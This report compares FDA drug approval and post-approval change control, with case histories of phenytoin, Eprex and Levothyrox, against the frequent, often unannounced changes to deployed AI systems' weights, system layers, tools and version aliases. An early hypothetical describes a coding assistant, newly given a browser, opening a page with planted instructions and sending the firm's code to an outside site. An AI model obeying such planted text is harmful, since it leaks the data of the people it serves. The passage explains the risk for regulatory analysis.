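# Fixed drugs and continually updated AI systems: can approval and monitoring keep pace with change?

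## What is approved when a drug is approved, and what is released when an AI system is released

Before selling a new medicine in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. Dozens of other regulators, including the European Medicines Agency, run similar systems. Under such systems, known as approval regulation, a firm must test its product and a regulator can refuse its release based on the results. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not need such approval before release. Since about 2016, lawyers, scientists and politicians have proposed an "FDA for AI", while others have argued that the comparison is a bad one. One reason for doubt is that a drug's composition stays the same for years, while a company can change an AI system within days for every user at once.

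### The drug

A new drug starts as a molecule, which its developer tests in the laboratory and on animals. If the results are good enough, trials on people follow, usually in three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) gives typical sizes. Phase 1 involves fewer than 100 people over several months and is used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and up to two years, and Phase 3 up to 3,000 volunteers and one to four years; both test whether the drug works and what harm it does. The developer and the FDA agree beforehand on the endpoints, the outcomes that will count as success or failure. The developer then submits the results and manufacturing data in a new drug application, which is a very large dossier. FDA staff examine it, sometimes with an outside advisory committee, and either approve the drug or ask for more evidence. An approved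 drug carries a label, the official text that states its uses, doses, risks and warnings. After approval, the FDA gathers reports of side effects and inspects factories. It can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

An approval covers one molecule, made by a documented process and sold for stated uses. The maker has to report later changes or seek approval for them. The upper figures for the three phases add up to more than six years of human trials. The tablet a patient swallows a decade later has the same composition as the tablet in the trial, so the results stay useful and the long wait is worthwhile.

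### The AI system

A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns input into output. Users interact with the model only through a system layer, which covers everything else that shapes behaviour. This layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see), filters that block some requests or answers, routing that sends a question to one model or another, and a limit on how much computing goes into each answer. It also includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task.

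Suppose a small firm uses a coding assistant to fix bugs. On Monday, the assistant can read the firm's files and propose edits. Overnight, the provider gives it a web browser without changing its weights. On Tuesday, it is more useful because it can look up the latest software documentation, but it can also open a page where a stranger has planted instructions, and it may be able to send some of the firm's code to an outside site. Tests run on Monday would not have covered any of this because the assistant had no browser then.

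The provider can change the weights too. One way is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, which costs less than training a new model from scratch. The provider might fine-tune the model on examples of good bug fixes and release the result as a new snapshot, a fixed version with its own identifier. The firm may not notice if its software requests the model by an alias, a name that the provider can point at successive snapshots, because the same request can reach one model on Wednesday and another on Thursday. A careful customer can request a particular snapshot instead, but that mainly keeps the weights fixed, and other parts of the system can still change, as they did when the browser was added.

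An AI provider releases a set of weights inside a system layer, under a name. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so an AI release has no obvious counterpart to the tablet.

### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

The comparison between drugs and AI predates ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms and that the FDA's past crises were a guide to those that dangerous algorithms might cause. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also called for drug-style trials of algorithms. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects these proposals and criticisms of them, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson's warning that pre-market approval would cause technological stagnation.

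The idea reached a much larger audience in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate hearing that the first priority was a safety review "like we use with the FDA" before a system was widely used. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could withdraw their licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute counted 43 submissions to a federal inquiry into AI accountability that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration, though few people who invoked the agency had worked out the details.

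Two research institutes that considered FDA-style approval for AI disagreed about where it should apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts and drew mostly on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices, recommended an approval gate for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, because risks spread most readily from them. It also recommended a second gate for applications in critical areas and asked developers to document the modifications they planned or could foresee. The AI Now Institute took no position on whether a new agency was needed and called "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thought FDA-style review suited finished applications, because an assessor can say what the product is for and check whether it works, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a base model in advance.

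Change is difficult to accommodate whether approval applies to the model or to the application. Approving only the model would have missed the coding assistant's browser. Application-level approval would have covered the browser, but it would have to be repeated whenever the supplier replaced the underlying model snapshot.

In May 2026 the White House, which had until then favoured a hands-off approach, revived the comparison. Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model was adept at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was studying an order under which such systems would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the testing would be compulsory. The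 order that followed in June created a voluntary review of up to 30 days, with no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said "There will not be an FDA for AI" in an interview that PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) summarised. Only weeks earlier, however, the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and had held up an OpenAI launch.

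Hassett's remark also drew a direct attack on the analogy. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argued that models are information products, closer to publishing than to medicine, and that American law has long rejected prior approval of speech. That objection would apply even to a model that never changed, but his point about pace is more relevant to updates. He wrote that developers work in cycles of months and that federal reviewers are slower; safety reviews of new aircraft, for example, take five to nine years. That figure is a weak guide because it covers entirely new designs, and a review of one altered model could be far smaller. But the mismatch in pace grows if changes between major models must also be reviewed.

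### What approval regulation needs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most careful account of what the drug system depends on. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. The paper defines approval regulation as a duty to test combined with a regulator's veto based on the test data. A duty to report test results does not meet this definition, and neither does a veto without a required test, which is roughly what Anthropic faced in 2026.

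The two halves support each other. A firm cannot sell a drug without good results, so the regulator can dictate how the firm obtains them, and the firm tests more than it otherwise would. The firm also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since its future profits depend on drugs still waiting for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell then set out six conditions that allow this arrangement to work for drugs, and examine how far frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) meets them.

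| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable unit to regulate | The molecule, which the law helps to define through categories such as "investigational new drug" | Fine-tuning and scaffolding alter a system's risks, and it is unclear when the result counts as new |
| Identifiable firms | Patents and the expense of trials make the developers well known | The original developers are well known for now; the companies that adapt and deploy models are harder to oversee |
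| Tests that measure risk | Specialists know the main harms, such as liver damage, and have statistics for them | Indicators of catastrophic risk are not well established |
| Testing that outsiders can see | Developers register drugs under study, and hospitals and funders know of the trials | Developers are reluctant to share information and document their tests unevenly |
| Development that outsiders can see | Insurers and prescribers make an unapproved product hard to sell | Small or foreign laboratories may escape notice, though large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide |
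| A supporting industry and institutions | The number of firms is manageable, and doctors control prescribing | Comparable professions and liability rules are at an early stage |

The unit of approval, first in the list, matters most for a product that keeps changing, because the other conditions depend on it. A test result applies to the particular product tested. If nobody can say whether Tuesday's assistant is the same product as Monday's, good tests and honest firms do not settle whether Monday's approval still holds. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and, above all, the lack of settled measures of catastrophic risk to be greater obstacles.

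Part of the difficulty is that companies all along the chain from developer to user can modify a model, and those further down often lack the expertise, money or access to test what they have made. In one scenario that Carpenter and Ezell sketch, a regulator decides with full information about the original model but never sees the modified one. Conversely, a developer may train a new model so similar to an old one that a fresh approval would add little.

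The same uncertainty affects evidence from use. When thousands of patients take one molecule, or receive one design of hip implant, a regulator can pool their experiences because the product was the same each time. But suppose 500 complaints come in about the coding assistant, some from before the browser was added and some from after, across four snapshots. The total means little until someone works out which complaints concern systems similar enough to count together. A regulator who learns of a fault in one version also has to judge which other versions share it.

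A legislature could define the unit of approval as the snapshot alone, or as the snapshot together with its tools and prompts. The law did something similar for drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell stress that the regulated molecule is partly a legal creation. A narrow definition would make almost every edit a new product that needs approval, while a broad one would let a single approval cover systems that behave quite differently. Where to draw the line depends on how much a provider's changes alter the system's behaviour, which has to be measured.

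Some of these conditions were also missing when drug regulation began. The federal law of 1906 gave the government no veto over new medicines. Congress required proof of safety before sale only in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects. Carpenter and Ezell therefore present the poor fit with AI as the current situation, which policy and better testing might change.

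### Opaque and unstable

Medical researchers who want AI tools to face drug-style trials have run into the same limit. At a workshop in Hanover in February 2025, 29 specialists in trustworthy AI and in the study of research methods repeatedly cited drug development as the model to follow, with phased tests first and surveillance afterwards. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) endorse the analogy as a rule of thumb but warn that with AI "the intervention itself is not necessarily fixed". Drugs typically have a stable, well-defined chemical composition, whereas an AI tool may change through software updates, retraining, shifts in the data it receives or adaptations in the clinic. Such change can happen even if the developer does nothing, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner and feeds unfamiliar images to the same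 weights.

This is the considered opinion of invited experts, mostly about medical tools, and it includes no measurements of how much such systems change. It does distinguish opacity from instability, which are easy to confuse. Tutt's original comparison rested on opacity, since drugs and algorithms can both work in ways that nobody fully understands. Bürger and colleagues point out that opacity does not prevent evaluation. Pharmacologists can establish that a drug helps patients without knowing its mechanism, and a trial of an AI tool can do the same. Instability is harder to deal with, because the trial may have tested a version that nobody uses any more.

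Regulators also monitor drugs after approval, but this is a weaker safeguard than approval itself. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act drops markedly once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies, even though the drugs, unlike continually updated AI systems, had not changed.

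Whether the drug model works for AI therefore depends on two practical questions. Can developers or regulators repeat the testing for each change, quickly and cheaply enough that the results describe the system people are using? And when testing misses a harm, can monitoring find it and trace it to a version before that version is gone?

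## How drug regulation keeps an approved product the same

A tablet stays the same for years partly because a dry, stable molecule in a sealed pack changes slowly. The maker also cannot alter a tablet once a patient has it. But the maker keeps producing new tablets and often has reason to make them differently, for instance when a supplier closes or a machine wears out. Change control limits these changes. It is the set of rules for deciding which changes to an approved product need notice, new evidence or new approval.

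Some molecules also change by themselves. Levothyroxine, a hormone taken daily for an underactive thyroid, breaks down in storage. It is among the drugs the FDA has recalled most often for being too weak, according to *Potency and Powder X-ray Diffraction (PXRD) Evaluation of Levothyroxine Sodium Tablets*. Manufacturers therefore sometimes have to change a drug's formulation to keep its strength the same.

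### What counts as the same drug

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves a specification, which lists tests, the method for each and the results that count as a pass. The tests cover five properties, which the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), illustrates with examples. Identity means that the product contains the right substance. Strength is the amount of active ingredient and how evenly it is spread across the tablets. Quality includes physical, chemical and biological properties, and purity concerns impurities and substances formed as the drug breaks down. Potency includes the drug's biological activity and how much of it reaches the bloodstream.

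A factory makes tablets in batches, each from a single manufacturing order. Staff test samples from every batch against the specification, and a batch that fails does not go on sale. The strictest authorities require a levothyroxine tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on its label, and to stay in that range until it expires. Under the definition the FDA published in the Federal Register in 2004, a specification covers ingredients, half-finished material and packaging as well as the finished drug.

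A batch can pass all these tests and still differ in a way nobody thought to test for. A company that changes how it makes a drug therefore has to consider what else the change might have affected.

### Which changes need permission

The main American rule is section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. The eCFR version in force in August 2026 requires a drug's maker to tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in its approved application, beyond the variations the application already allows. The maker must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling the altered drug. The timing and paperwork depend on how likely the change is to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

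| Potential for harm | What the maker files | When sales can start | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (a major change) | A supplement to the application, with data | After the FDA approves it | A new method of sterilising the drug |
| Moderate | A supplement, with data | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects | Loosening a test limit to match an official pharmacopoeia |
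| Moderate, in categories the FDA has singled out | A supplement, with data | As soon as the FDA receives it | Adding a test that gives more assurance of quality |
| Minimal (a minor change) | An entry in the next annual report, with data | At once | Removing an ingredient that only affects colour |

During the 30 days, FDA staff can reply that the change is a major one or that information is missing, and either reply puts sales of the altered drug on hold. If they later reject a change already on the market, they can order the maker to stop selling the altered drug. Companies can also use the immediate route to strengthen safety warnings on the label. The annual report must fully describe even minor changes and give the date each took effect. When a company puts several changes in one supplement, the strictest tier among them applies to all, as Niles (2025) explained in slides for an industry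 conference.

Some changes are too large for a supplement. For one type of application, which relies partly on studies by others, the rule defines when a modified product becomes a "different drug". A product counts as different if it has a new active ingredient or enters the body by a new route, such as by injection instead of as a tablet. A change in inactive ingredients also counts if it requires a separate clinical study.

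The tiers are also based on experiments. In the 1990s the FDA paid for research at the University of Maryland and other universities into which manufacturing changes affect how tablets perform. It then wrote guidance that relaxed its control over changes unlikely to matter. Congress put this approach into law in 1997, and the 2004 rule implemented it. Several of the companies and trade associations that commented on the draft complained of extra paperwork, but the FDA expected fewer changes to need approval before sale. The agency can still move types of change between tiers as knowledge improves. Sorting changes by risk works only if someone can roughly predict which ones are dangerous, and for ordinary tablets much of that knowledge exists.

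### One change from proposal to sale

Most of a tablet is made up of excipients, ingredients other than the drug that add bulk, hold the powder together or help the tablet break up in the stomach. They make up at least 99.9% of levothyroxine tablets, according to *A Comparative pH‐Dissolution Profile Analysis of Selected Commercial Levothyroxine Formulations in Lebanon*. Suppose an American company wants to replace lactose, a common filler, with mannitol because its active ingredient keeps better with mannitol.

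The company first works out how serious the change is. The FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), which still guides such decisions, divides changes to inactive ingredients (excipients) into three levels. Level 1 covers changes unlikely to have any detectable effect, such as small shifts in the ingredients' proportions, totaling up to 5% of the tablet's weight. In a 200 mg tablet, the maker could add 5 mg of lactose and remove 5 mg of cellulose. Level 2 allows shifts twice as large. Both limits apply to the total change from the approved recipe, so the company cannot move far from it through a series of small changes. Replacing one filler with another is a Level 3 change and needs the most evidence.

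The company now makes test batches with mannitol and checks them against the specification. It stores tablets for three months under accelerated conditions, typically warmer and damper than a pharmacy shelf, to see whether they decay. One batch will do if the drug has been on the market long enough, usually five years for a new molecule. Otherwise the FDA may ask for three.

The next step is a dissolution test. A machine stirs old and new tablets in a liquid, and technicians measure how much of the drug has dissolved after 15, 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes, or until the curve flattens. They can compare the two curves by calculating a similarity factor, f2 = 50 × log10(100 / √(1 + D)), where D is the average of the squared gaps between the curves in percentage points. Identical curves score 100. A gap of ten points at every measurement gives a score of about 50, the lowest that counts as similar.

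A Level 3 change also calls for a bioequivalence study in people. Healthy volunteers take the old and new versions on separate occasions, and researchers measure the drug in their blood over the following hours or days. The area under the curve of blood concentration over time, or AUC, shows how much of the drug the body has been exposed to. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the average AUCs, new over old, usually has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The FDA may waive the study if the company has already shown that dissolution in the laboratory predicts levels in the blood.

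The company submits all of this to the FDA in a supplement and cannot sell the mannitol tablets until the agency approves it. The company continues its long-term storage tests afterwards and includes the results in its annual reports.

No one has checked whether the new tablet still treats the disease. The original trials showed that a certain amount of this molecule in the blood helps patients, so a new tablet that delivers the same amount at the same speed should help them equally. Differences between two recipes also tend to show up more readily in blood levels than in patients' symptoms, so a small study of volunteers can be more informative than another large trial. This reasoning assumes that the excipients have no effects of their own and that comparing averages is good enough for each patient. Makers have changed excipients with bad results at least twice, and a third case is disputed.

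### Phenytoin in Brisbane, 1968

Phenytoin prevents epileptic seizures, but the useful dose is close to the poisonous one. Doctors aim for 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre of blood. In 1968, patients in Brisbane, Australia, taking one brand of phenytoin capsule began to show signs of poisoning after the maker replaced the filler, calcium sulfate, with lactose.

According to *Are Excipients Inert?* (Amaral Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018), investigators found that calcium sulfate in the old capsules had interfered with the phenytoin, so some of the drug passed through patients unabsorbed. With lactose, far more reached the blood. A dose that suited a patient on the old capsules could therefore become an overdose on the new ones, even though the label did not need to change. By 1972, four years after the outbreak, the investigators had reported that almost a quarter of the phenytoin in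 the old capsules had altered solubility, and they suspected that it had turned into a calcium salt.

Amaral Silva and colleagues repeated some of the chemistry with modern instruments. Phenytoin sodium and calcium sulfate reacted when water was present but not when dry. The researchers also filled capsules with the drug and either calcium sulfate or lactose, then compared them in a standard dissolution test in water. The f2 score was 52, just inside the range that counts as similar. Their capsules were fresh, unlike the originals, so the original change might not have passed. Still, a manufacturer that relied on this test alone could well have missed the problem, which is a good argument for testing in people. For drugs with a narrow margin between too little and too much, the FDA recommends a human study for any change of composition above Level 1, according to Zhang's (2024) slides on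 the agency's guidance.

Lactose was involved again half a century later, when Pfizer announced small changes to Dilantin, its brand of phenytoin, in July 2018. The changes included adding lactose to the 30 mg capsule. This time there was an announcement and evidence of bioequivalence. According to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2019), the country's monitoring centre still received three reports of seizures associated with the change. Because people with epilepsy have seizures for many reasons, three reports are weak evidence that the change was responsible. Medsafe advised against switching between brands of phenytoin even when studies have found them equivalent.

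### Biological medicines and Eprex

Chemists can describe a small molecule such as phenytoin completely, but a biological medicine is harder to characterize. It is often a large protein made by living cells, and it is usually a mixture of slightly different forms that depends on the cells and on how the factory treats them. GaBI Online's *Epoetin alfa and pure red cell aplasia* (2010) repeats an industry saying that "the process is the product". Most therapeutic proteins can also provoke an immune response, which the usual measurements of strength and purity may not predict.

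The American rule for these medicines, in the eCFR's *Changes to an approved application*, has similar tiers but stricter requirements. The maker of an ordinary drug has to assess the effects of a change, but the maker of one of these medicines must demonstrate that the change does no harm to the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. It must also report changes in responsible personnel as well as equipment, and get approval before selling a product made from a new cell line or a new master cell bank, the frozen stock from which later production grows. Influenza vaccines, whose strains can change every year, are a special case. To show that a change does no harm, companies carry out a comparability exercise, in which they compare the structure, purity, biological activity and stability of the old and new product. They add studies in animals or people if doubts remain.

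Such an exercise can still miss a serious problem. Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Many people with kidney disease need it because their kidneys make too little of the hormone. Until 1998, Eprex contained human serum albumin, a blood protein. McGill University reported concern that albumin could carry a virus, and new European regulations required its removal. The maker replaced it with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like stabiliser.

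Casadevall's *Immune-response and adverse reactions* lists the tests that supported the change. The maker compared the old and new versions chemically, checked their purity and stability, and measured blood levels and effects in healthy volunteers. Regulators did not require studies in patients.

Then some patients stopped responding to the drug. Their immune systems had made antibodies against it, which also blocked the hormone their own bodies produced. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they came to depend on transfusions. In the ten years before the change, doctors had published only three cases of such antibodies. Casadevall later counted at least 237 cases of the condition among kidney patients on drugs of this type, 189 of whom had taken only the albumin-free Eprex.

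Cases began to increase in 1998 and peaked in 2001 in France, England and Spain and in 2002 in Canada. The delay was partly because patients had typically used the drug for 11 months before they became anaemic, and some for several years, and partly because the harm was rare. Estimates for Eprex between 1998 and 2003 range from 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patients per year, according to *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta*. At the highest rate, a large Phase 3 trial that followed 3,000 patients for a year would have produced one or two cases, and at the lowest rate probably none. A full clinical trial of the new version might therefore have missed the harm, and Casadevall concluded that only monitoring after approval can detect harms this rare.

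The exact cause is still uncertain. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* names the rubber stoppers in the prefilled syringes as the most probable source. The stabiliser, polysorbate 80, drew compounds out of the rubber, and these may have provoked an immune response. If so, neither the hormone nor the stabiliser did the damage alone, and testing each ingredient separately would have missed it. The main alternative, which *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* also describes, is that the albumin-free version was less stable in heat. The maker addressed both possibilities by coating the stoppers and tightening control of refrigeration. European regulators ruled out injection under the skin for kidney patients, the route that accounted for nearly all the cases. Outside Thailand, Casadevall counted three cases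 worldwide with the coated stoppers, which the maker had used exclusively since March 2004.

### Levothyrox in France, 2017

Outsourcing-Pharma's *No fraud, no conspiracy, no error* (2017) reports that the French medicines agency, ANSM, asked the German company Merck in 2012 to make its levothyroxine tablets more stable. Merck replaced the lactose with mannitol and citric acid and did not change the hormone. ANSM approved the new version, sold in France as Levothyrox, in September 2016. It went on sale on 27 March 2017 and replaced the old version. About 2.2 million patients had switched by the end of June, most of them without asking to.

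The agency expected some problems because small differences in absorption matter with this hormone. It opened a safety investigation before the first new tablets were sold. From August, many patients reported cramps, headaches, dizziness and hair loss. There were 9,000 reports by mid-September, when the government announced the return of the old version, according to Medical Xpress' *France restores old thyroid drug after complaints over new one* (2017). By April 2018 the total was 31,411, or about 1.4% of the patients who had taken the new tablets.

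ANSM's *Enquête officielle (3 ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018) concluded that the symptoms were the known ones for thyroid hormones but that their frequency was "totally unexpected", and it could not explain them. The change had clearly upset some patients' hormone balance. But 67% of the 1,745 patients whose thyroid status was on record before and after the switch had the same complaints despite normal results for TSH, the hormone that doctors measure to check the thyroid. The agency decided that no number of further reports of this kind would settle the matter.

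ANSM's *Les études menées et les analyses en laboratoire* also summarises a study of health-insurance records that found no increase in deaths, hospital stays or sick leave of a week or more. But patients on the new version made about 360,000 extra visits to doctors, a rise of 2%, mostly between August and October 2017. The agency's own laboratories found comparable amounts of the hormone in both versions. These findings are fairly good evidence against widespread severe harm, but much weaker evidence about fatigue or dizziness, which may never lead to a hospital stay.

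Merck had tested the new version against stricter European limits than usual because levothyroxine has a narrow margin. The limits for the ratio of average exposure were 0.90 to 1.11 instead of 0.80 to 1.25, and the tablets met them in a study of 204 healthy volunteers. After ANSM published the raw data, Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, calculated the ratio for each volunteer. Only 67 volunteers (32.8%) fell between 0.90 and 1.11. High and low values had cancelled out in the average, with 40 volunteers below 0.80 and 39 above 1.25.

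That result is less serious than it looks. The volunteers' own bodies make the hormone, and the official method subtracts this natural level first. Without the subtraction, 83.3% of the volunteers were within the limits. Concordet and colleagues reply that healthy people can compensate by cutting their own production, which many patients cannot do. Each volunteer also took each version only once. Absorption varies from day to day even with identical tablets, so some of the spread would have appeared even if the tablets had not changed. Separating this variation from the effect of the change would take a study in which each person takes each version more than once. Merck's scientists said it was unclear how to interpret the individual figures. Concordet (2019) took this as an admission that the trial could not show whether patients could safely switch, but did not claim to have proved that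 switching was unsafe.

Chemists have suggested ways the new ingredients might matter. *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns*, for example, argues that citric acid could turn some of the hormone into a less soluble form. Publicity may also explain part of the surge, since press coverage was intense and tiredness and headaches are common at any time. Patients dated most of their first symptoms to June and July, before the mass reporting began, but many gave those dates afterwards, from memory. The evidence does not rule out either explanation, and both may be partly right. The old version, sold as Euthyrox, is due to remain in French pharmacies until the end of 2028 (Coucke-Haddad, 2025, *Lévothyrox*).

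### Few changes and a way back

A "fixed" drug is one whose maker rarely changes it and records each change. The new Levothyrox first went on sale about five years after ANSM's request, even though the only purpose was to make the same hormone more stable. During that time, patients had to keep using the less stable tablets. But the slow pace also gives doctors and regulators years of experience with one version before the next one replaces it, which is enough time to notice a harm that emerges as slowly as the one from Eprex.

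The investigations were possible because investigators knew exactly what had changed and when. For Eprex, American patients formed an accidental control group. They continued to receive epoetin alfa with albumin under other brand names and had no comparable rise in red cell aplasia, which pointed to the new formulation. In France, the old Levothyrox formulation still existed, so the government could offer it again within six months of the switch, before anyone had agreed on what was wrong.

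Thailand's experience shows how much drug monitoring depends on records of which product each patient received. Casadevall reported nine cases of red cell aplasia there over 6,500 patient-years of Eprex use, compared with three over 120,000 patient-years in the rest of the world. The rate in Thailand was more than fifty times the rate elsewhere. Pharmacies could not guarantee refrigeration, illegal imports and counterfeits were in circulation, and seven copies of the drug were on sale. Patients often switched products with no record of which they had received, and specialists had to set up a registry of patients for whom treatment had stopped working.

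## What changes in a deployed AI system, how often, and whether outsiders can tell

A medicine's pack carries a batch number, and a clinic that records it can tell years later which product a patient received. The closest equivalent for an AI system is the model name that software sends with each request or a chatbot displays. At best, this name identifies the weights but not the system layer around them.

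Others besides the provider can make changes. Customers build products on top of a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and alter these "open weights". Other companies, called hosts, run models from many developers on their own computers. Software usually reaches a provider's or host's model through an application programming interface (API).

| What changes | Who can change it | When users get the change | Does the model's name change? |
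|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through more training | The provider, and some customers through fine-tuning | For an alias, from the day of release to about a week later; for a fixed snapshot, never | A new snapshot gets a new name, but an alias keeps the old one |
| Weights, through compression | The provider or host | At the next request | Usually not |
| System prompt, filters, routing | The provider or host; customers can add instructions and filters | At the next request | No |
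| Tools, retrieval (the documents a system looks things up in), scaffold | The provider and the customer | Often at the next step of a task | Rarely |
| Computing budget | The provider sets a default, and customers can often change it | At the next request | No |
| The model behind a chatbot | The provider | As soon as the provider switches | The chatbot may show only a general name |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever has a copy | When that person installs the change | That person decides |

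### Weights

Providers change a model's weights mostly by training it further. In July 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated only the later stages of training for its V4-Flash model and released the result under the same name. In September it retired V4-Flash and sent requests for that name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, a customer who had requested deepseek-v4-flash since April would have used three different models in under five months without changing any code.

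Weights can also change without training. A company can compress a model by storing each weight with less numerical precision, which is called quantisation. The model then needs less memory and can run faster, but the rounding slightly alters its calculations. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes, gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Together AI hosts the model in a format that uses about four bits per weight. Groq also hosts it but does not disclose the precision.

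Customers of the large providers are losing the ability to change weights themselves. In May 2025, Google shut down the last model that customers of its Gemini API could fine-tune. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers in January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

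People who download open weights can fine-tune or compress them and offer the result to others under any name. The developer cannot update those copies or take them back, so a copy with a dangerous fault can stay in use indefinitely, as can one that somebody has tested thoroughly.

### The system layer

A provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates.

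Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name, but its *Model IDs and versioning* excludes the surrounding infrastructure from that promise, including the request router, the safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, and the logic that picks each word. If a previously stable model behaves oddly, the company considers a change in this infrastructure the most likely cause. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into answers.

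Bug fixes also change how a model behaves. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the fix, so it was not a silent update (a change that materially affects behaviour without a public notice that ties it to a named version and date). But the models kept the same names, so anyone who tested Sol on images on 24 September had tested a system that was replaced the next day.

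Tools can change in the middle of a task. Since October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace the tools in a running session, and some of the new tools are available the next time the system calls the model. Google began a public preview of a similar feature on 3 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google's feature also lets developers send new system instructions mid-conversation. A developer could now give the coding assistant described earlier its web browser while it is fixing a bug.

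Developers can often set the computing budget; otherwise the provider's default applies. OpenAI's default reasoning effort was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5. A firm that relied on the default when moving from one of these models to the next changed both the model and its reasoning effort.

Providers occasionally give a changed system layer its own name. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four existing models, each with a scaffold for clinical questions and a search index of medical sources. Customers request them by separate names, such as gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare.

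### Chatbots, interfaces and hosts

A chatbot and an API from the same company can run different versions. DeepSeek updated its API but not its app or website on 31 July 2026, then updated all three on 17 October. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI introduced chat-latest, an alias developers can use for the newest model in ChatGPT. By 24 November, it had moved the alias to a new snapshot five times, about once every 41 days. OpenAI did not describe in its changelog entries for these moves how the new snapshots behave differently.

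Chatbot users usually have less information than developers. Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models through the web interface, which showed no fixed version identifier, so they had to record the visible name and the time instead. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed all their tests, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. They thought this suggested a silent infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so chance is at least as good an explanation, and a record of the model version would have helped to settle the question.

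An AI system can also vary with the company that hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, even when both run the same GPT-5 model. Hosts may also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

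### How often new versions arrive

The main model families have recently had a new version every two to three months. The averages below come from dates in the companies' release logs and on endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software is supported. They leave out smaller and specialised variants.

| Model line | Releases | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's most capable general models, GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | August 2025 to November 2026 | 67 days |
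| Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4 to 5.5 | 8 | May 2025 to September 2026 | 70 days |
| Google's Gemini Flash, 2.5 to 3.8 | 6 | June 2025 to September 2026 | 88 days |
| Models behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat | 10 | May 2024 to December 2025 | 63 days |

Some gaps between releases were much shorter than the averages. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash within 43 days. Anthropic released 15 Claude models between the start of 2026 and late November, counting every size and variant.

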